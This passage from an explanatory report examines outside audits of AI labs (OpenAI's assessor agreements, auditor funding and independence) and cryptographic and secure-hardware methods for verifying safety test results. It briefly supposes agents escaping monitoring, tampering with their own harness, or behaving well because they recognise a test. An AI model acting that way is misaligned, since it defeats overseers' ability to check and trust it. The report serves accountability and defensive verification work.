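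OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

Transluce also presents its pilot as a first step. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information on how test results influence release decisions. They haven't finalised the details.

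The criticism that the terms are too short applies less to some tasks than to others. Transluce's six weeks include about 30 working days, before subtracting holidays, which is more than the 20 that the EU's code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. That may be enough time to find weaknesses in a set of tests, but it isn't enough to watch how a company behaves through a full cycle of training, internal use and release.

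The assessors' narrow scope is the more serious problem. Thezvi points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four could do excellent work without asking whether staff responded to alerts on time or launched a model before finishing its safety review. By contrast, METR's remit at Anthropic includes the company's practices.

OpenAI's agreements are useful, and critics such as Nathan Calvin (quoted by thezvi) call them a reasonable first step, but they don't fulfil Altman's promise. OpenAI could have avoided much of the criticism by describing the agreements as four limited assessments and giving a date for broader access.

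### The three dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators.

thezvi gives the ostensible reason for the dismissals as inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety, and leaves open whether they were justified. In thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the dismissals appear as something OpenAI felt forced to do.

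The researchers say they fear OpenAI is retreating from its promise. Korbak argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access instead of being hired for a specific job, and he called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, he wrote, nobody had a good answer.

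Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing confidentiality, even when an employee means well. Outside assessors would get less access if companies couldn't trust their own staff with confidential information. The researchers have a personal stake in the dispute, but they also know how OpenAI worked with outsiders. Readers can check their criticism of the November agreements by comparing the published terms with Altman's words, regardless of why the researchers were dismissed.

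The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors, whether or not OpenAI was justified. An employee explaining records to an outsider often has to decide on the spot what to mention. If a mistake could end their career, they will probably say less. Companies can reduce this fear by writing down what staff may tell assessors, naming someone who can answer questions quickly, and promising not to punish honest mistakes.

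### Who pays the assessors

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that some evaluators have objected to such ties in an open letter. They want assessors who work inside a company to have no other major business dealings with it.

A hypothetical example shows the reason for such a rule. If a firm earned $2 million from assessing a company and $100 million from a partnership with it, a harsh report could put the larger sum at risk. The individual assessors might be completely honest, but their employer would have a strong reason to keep the client happy.

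Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The open letter's standard is stricter. A firm as large as Accenture might not depend on Anthropic, so it could meet Anthropic's standard and still fail the letter's. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting aren't settled yet.

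Nonprofits can avoid the problem of fees by raising their own money. METR relies on donations but can't accept them from employees of frontier developers, who might own shares that would lose value after a bad report. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot, but OpenAI is covering computing costs and providing equipment and a temporary workspace.

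METR uses its free access to companies' models for research and engineering as well as evaluations. But it depends more on private access, because donors could pay for model use but couldn't get an evaluator into a company's offices.

Evaluators funded by donations can still be short of staff. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. An evaluator with few qualified people may find it hard to replace anyone a company rejects, or to rotate staff before they get too close to the people they assess.

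Goodfire's position is different because it sells the technology it will use. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire may still find it awkward to assess a possible buyer. Its work could make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public a reliable outside judgement of them.

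Personal ties matter too, because few people work in this field. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center. Christiano, who now leads the center, is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, according to Mother Jones. He also sits on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, which METR is assessing. None of this shows that anyone has acted improperly, and such ties could make an assessor better informed or more critical. But assessors should disclose them and say who stayed out of which decisions.

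Either of Brundage's proposals, pooling industry money or having companies pay an auditor they don't choose, would make an auditor's future work depend less on favourable reports. Neither would help much if the company could still refuse access. A legal right to enter and inspect records would solve that problem, but someone would have to decide which assessors should have it.

### How to read an announcement

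An assessor's independence depends on more than who pays. A well-funded nonprofit can do little if the company chooses every document it sees, while a paid firm with full access and the right to publish might still produce a useful report. Readers can compare arrangements by asking the same questions about each one:

| Question | Reassuring answer | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Donors, a government or a shared fund; the assessor lists any free computing and other business with the company | The company pays, and also buys or sells other services |
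| Who sets the scope? | The assessor chooses the questions and can follow up on unexpected findings | The company limits the work to one model, run or test and can refuse changes |
| Who selects the evidence? | The assessor draws samples from complete records and chooses whom to interview in private | The company supplies selected transcripts and approved staff |
| Who can publish? | The assessor, with redactions only for stated reasons | The company must approve the text, or can keep whole subjects out of it |
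| What do readers learn when the company refuses access? | What the assessor asked for, the reason for the refusal and which conclusions it weakens | Nothing, or only that "some information was unavailable" |

Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare their conditions without searching through several announcements.

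A count of refusals doesn't show how much they limited an assessment. Suppose a company grants 11 of an assessor's 12 requests. The refused request might be for an old training manual, or for the only logs that show what unmonitored agents did. If the company claims that its agents never tried to escape, withholding those logs leaves the claim largely unchecked.

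## Checking claims with cryptography and secure hardware

Cryptography and secure hardware can let outsiders check some claims about a safety test without seeing the model or the questions. Developers could publish cryptographic fingerprints of their transcripts today with very little effort. Secure hardware has run private tests on one of Google's smaller commercial models, while mathematical proofs have so far worked mainly on open models. No developer appears to have published a safety result backed by any of these methods. All of the methods are harder to apply to agents than to models that only answer questions.

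### Hash commitments

A hash is a fingerprint of a file, often 64 characters long. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A company that publishes a hash therefore commits to the file's contents without revealing them. If it releases the file later, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed.

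A developer should publish a hash of its test questions, scoring code and danger thresholds before the first run. This would have let OpenAI keep its gpt-oss thresholds private and prove later that it hadn't changed them. Outsiders could guess the contents of a short file such as "20%" and check the guess by hashing it, so the developer should add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

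Transcripts need a slightly different method, because an auditor usually wants to see only some of them. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks ten times each and has 10,000 transcripts. It can commit to all of them with a tree of hashes:

1. The company numbers the transcripts, adds a random string to each and hashes them, which gives 10,000 hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 5,000. It repeats this until one hash, called the root, remains after 14 rounds.
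3. It publishes the root and the number of transcripts.
4. Only then does the auditor draw a random sample, using a number that nobody could have known in advance, such as the next lottery result.
5. The company hands over the chosen transcripts, their random strings and the 14 neighbouring hashes that connect each one to the root.

If the sample includes transcript 6,402, the auditor hashes it, hashes the result together with the hash of transcript 6,401, and continues up the tree. The final hash must match the published root. The 14 other hashes needed for this check take up only 448 bytes and reveal nothing useful about the other 9,999 transcripts.

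The root lets the auditor detect whether the company edited embarrassing transcripts after learning which ones the auditor wanted, because any edit changes the hash at every level above, including the root. The company could still refuse to hand over a transcript, but the auditor would know which one was missing.

### Missing records

A hash shows that nobody has altered a record since the company committed to it, but not that the record was complete or accurate at the time. The company could have run 12,000 tests, deleted the worst 2,000 and built a valid hash tree from the rest. It could also have edited transcripts before hashing them.

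If the company publishes its plan in advance, such as ten runs of each of 1,000 tasks, and numbers every run, any missing runs will be obvious. Committing to each transcript as soon as the run ends leaves the company less time to edit it. But neither measure would reveal a secret rehearsal of the whole test, so the auditor still needs computing records to look for extra runs.

Nian and colleagues describe a similar problem within a single transcript. If an agent's record contains no approval step, the agent may have skipped it, or the software may have failed to log it. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but the researchers consider the problem unsolved.

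### Secure hardware

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. As software loads, the chip hashes each layer and signs the results using a secret the manufacturer built into it. This signed message is called a hardware attestation. Before sending any data, an outsider can check that the attestation came from a genuine chip and that the hashes match the software they expected.

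*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for running safety tests in enclaves. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the questions and scoring code. The auditor then encrypts these and sends them to the enclave, and the developer does the same with the model. The enclave runs the test, signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, questions and code, and publishes it in a public log. This process hides the model's weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer.

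Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Because the enclaves couldn't use a GPU, the test was slow and expensive:

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

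The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's introduction gives the GPU figure as 21.7 times, but by its own cost figures, that is the gap between an ordinary processor and a GPU. An agent would need about 30 hours to write 200,000 tokens at the enclave's speed and 17 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times with GPUs that support enclaves.

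Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to fit it into the enclave, which probably explains much of its lower accuracy. An enclave can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two are equally dangerous.

Enclaves also have security flaws. Researchers have extracted secrets by observing a chip's behaviour from outside and by interfering with its memory. Running the same test on several manufacturers' chips would make a false result less likely but increase the risk of a leak, because breaking any one chip would expose the model and the questions.

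### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in which the evaluator couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first such evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. Flash Lite was the cheapest model in a family that was already more than a year old.

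AVERI tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. The test ran on a single Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud, according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts.

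The hardest problem was that each side normally wants to read any program that will handle its secrets, but both had code they wanted to keep private. The proposed solution would let each side hide parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out of the enclave. An evaluator could then accept code that it can't fully read.

The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Google's model relied on proprietary components that were too difficult to replace, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted", a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

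These gaps matter because an enclave's protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not working together to break it, and here the cloud provider also owned the model. The setup probably protects well against accidental leaks of test questions into training data, which was its main purpose, but it offers less assurance against a company determined to cheat.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, not from measurements in the pilot. They found that the main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. The pilot also produced no public safety result. MINT Research reports that AVERI sent Google a confidential assessment and that nobody published a score.

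### Analysing records without reading them

The nonprofit OpenMined developed PySyft, the software that coordinated the pilot. OpenMined's broader aim is "structured transparency", which *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* defines as enabling useful work with information without enabling its misuse. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial, run in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. That trial used the old open model GPT-2 and public questions, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

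The same approach can give auditors access to a company's records. OpenMined's *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability*, a submission to a US government agency, proposes that auditors write statistical analyses to run on a company's data. It cites a partnership with Twitter to study political bias in the platform's recommendations.

An auditor could check monitoring coverage with a program that counts the agent runs missing from the monitor's log. The auditor would develop the program on fake records in the same format, and the company would approve it and run it on the real ones. The auditor would get the count without reading customers' emails.

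The company could still leave records out, so it should commit to the full set with a hash before it sees the auditor's program. This kind of access works best for questions the auditor already knows to ask. Someone reading the original records might notice a strange message that a prepared analysis would miss.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers used in it. For a safety test, the developer would first publish a commitment to its model's weights, then run the model on a question and produce a proof that those weights gave the answer. Outsiders could check the proof without having the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

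To prove a whole score, the developer would also have to prove that the scoring code graded the answers correctly. This is easy for multiple-choice questions but much harder when another language model grades the answers, because that model's calculations need a proof too.

South and colleagues took an early step in 2024 with a system that generates such proofs for machine-learning models. Schnabl and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude slower than their own method. Researchers have since handled much larger models, although the results aren't directly comparable:

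| System | Model | What it proved |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | The full calculation, with hidden weights and some approximations |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | The full, exact calculation, without zero knowledge |
| Seal, Then Sample | Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | Five of the calculation's 163 parts |

In its comparison of earlier systems, *Sable* (2026) reports that FlashProve has produced a zero-knowledge proof for a much larger model. The record for a full proof is therefore probably well above 32 billion parameters. But Trask and colleagues write that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters.

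The 70-billion-parameter result in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) is limited. The system committed to all 163 parts of the calculation but proved only five of them, two fixed and three chosen at random. A company that swapped in a completely different model would almost certainly fail this check, but one that falsified a single part outside the fixed two would have only about a 2% chance of being caught. The test also used a context of only eight tokens, and running the model in the required form took roughly 13 hours.

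Sampling can be very fast, though. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a model's entire calculation with a tree of hashes and reveals only a few paths through the tree. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. The drawback is that the person checking sees some of the model's weights.

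Full proofs are getting faster too. Sable takes about 15 to 24 milliseconds per token for its 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 200,000-token agent run would take 50 to 80 minutes to prove, and 400 such runs would take two to three weeks on one GPU. This is probably an underestimate, because the work per token increases as the context grows. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which tested much smaller models on ordinary processors, increasing the context from 4 to 32 tokens made proofs take about 1.8 times as long.

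### The model that customers use

A verified test result is of little use to customers if the company serves them a different model. The simplest safeguard is to publish a hash of the tested model and include it in the model's name. But customers who use the model over the internet can't hash its weights themselves, so they have to trust the company to label it correctly.

Schnabl and colleagues address this by running the public service inside an enclave as well. The enclave looks up the audit result in the public log and won't start if the model's hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model and its audit score. If the model later does something the audit should have caught, the customer can take that statement to a regulator.

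A zero-knowledge proof could do the same job without special hardware. With *NanoZK* (2026), for example, a customer checks that the commitment to the weights matches the model the company claims to use. Producing a proof for every answer would be far too slow for most services, but once customers have their answers, a company could let them request proofs for a few chosen at random.

A cheaper option is to send the served model the same prompts every day and look for changes in its answers. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of continuous monitoring because an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. A sudden shift suggests that something has changed but doesn't identify the cause.

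### Audrey Tang's proposal for replayable tests

Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, combined several of these methods in an August 2026 proposal, *safety cases we can check together 2*. Tang starts from the premise that outsiders can't currently confirm that a system card's transcripts are complete, or that the card describes the model they are using, since "Model 4.5" might be a different model tomorrow.

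Under the proposal, each released version of a model would carry a hash in its name. The developer would run the system card's tests inside an enclave, which would record complete transcripts and sign them. A copy of the exact model would go into escrow, to be made public on a schedule agreed in advance. Once it was public, anyone could rerun the tests and compare the results. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could confirm that the model had produced particular outputs.

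Tang suggests releasing a model once public models surpass it on every risk that developers track. By then, the original tests might be several years old, and rerunning them would be too late to affect the launch. But a developer would have a strong reason not to falsify its results if it knew outsiders would eventually rerun the tests. The plan depends on who holds the escrowed copy, since a thief would get the whole model, and on who decides that the release condition has been met.

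### Replaying an agent's run

Exact replay is difficult even for a chatbot. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the developer has to record the random numbers or turn the randomness off. Small rounding differences between computers can still change a token. If each token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming out differently, a run of 200,000 tokens would match exactly only about 14% of the time. For an agent, one different word could lead it to open a different file, after which the two runs would have little in common.

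Live websites make this worse, because prices, pages and search results change. A tester can save every page the agent saw and show it the same pages again, but won't have a saved page for a link the agent didn't click the first time. Enclaves protect secrets by restricting outgoing messages, so an agent that needs the open internet can't easily run in one. Simulated websites avoid this, but they are less realistic.

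An auditor can still check a transcript one step at a time. They give the model the recorded history up to an action and measure how likely the model is to choose that action next. If many of the recorded actions are extremely unlikely, someone probably edited the transcript or produced it with another model. This check works even if the websites have changed, but the auditor needs access to the model's word probabilities.

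The developer would have to hash the harness's instructions, tools, permissions, memory, filters and time limits as well as the model's weights. A single hash for the whole system wouldn't show whether the developer had corrected a spelling mistake or removed a safety filter, because any change produces a completely different hash. It is better to publish a separate hash for each part, so that readers can see which one changed. The developer can't do this for a search engine or other outside service, because its owner can change it at any time.

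Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop an agent that tampers with its own harness, because the software's hash would no longer match. This would be valuable in a hacking test, but the chip measures each layer of software as it loads, so detecting a later change would probably require further measurements during the run.

### Valid proofs of bad tests

None of these methods can show that a test measured the right thing. If the payment page in the flight-booking test is broken, an enclave will still correctly sign a failure rate of zero. It will also sign results from tasks that reject correct answers, or from a model that behaves well because it recognises the test.

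A company could also run the same test in five enclaves and publish only the best score, with a genuine attestation. Publishing every result automatically in a public log would expose the other four runs if they finished, but whoever hosts an enclave can usually switch it off before then. The log should therefore record the start of each test as well as its result.

### What developers could use now

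| Method | Possible now | Needs new engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitments | Committing to tests, scoring code, thresholds and transcripts | Showing that no runs are missing |
| Secure hardware | Private question-and-answer tests of models that fit on one GPU | Models spread across many GPUs; agents that use live websites |
| Analyses of private records | Counting runs and monitoring failures in existing logs | Confirming that the logs are complete |
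| Zero-knowledge proofs | Short demonstrations on open models | The largest private models and long agent runs |
| Identity of the served model | Publishing a hash for each part of the system | Evidence with every answer that the hashes match |
| Replay | Checking recorded steps one at a time | Exact repetition of long runs |

Google DeepMind has come closest to using one of these methods for a published safety result, since its pilot involved a real commercial model and a real private test. It did not publish the score with its attestation, which would have completed the process. A developer that wants to start with something simpler could publish the root of a hash tree, which takes up one line in a system card.
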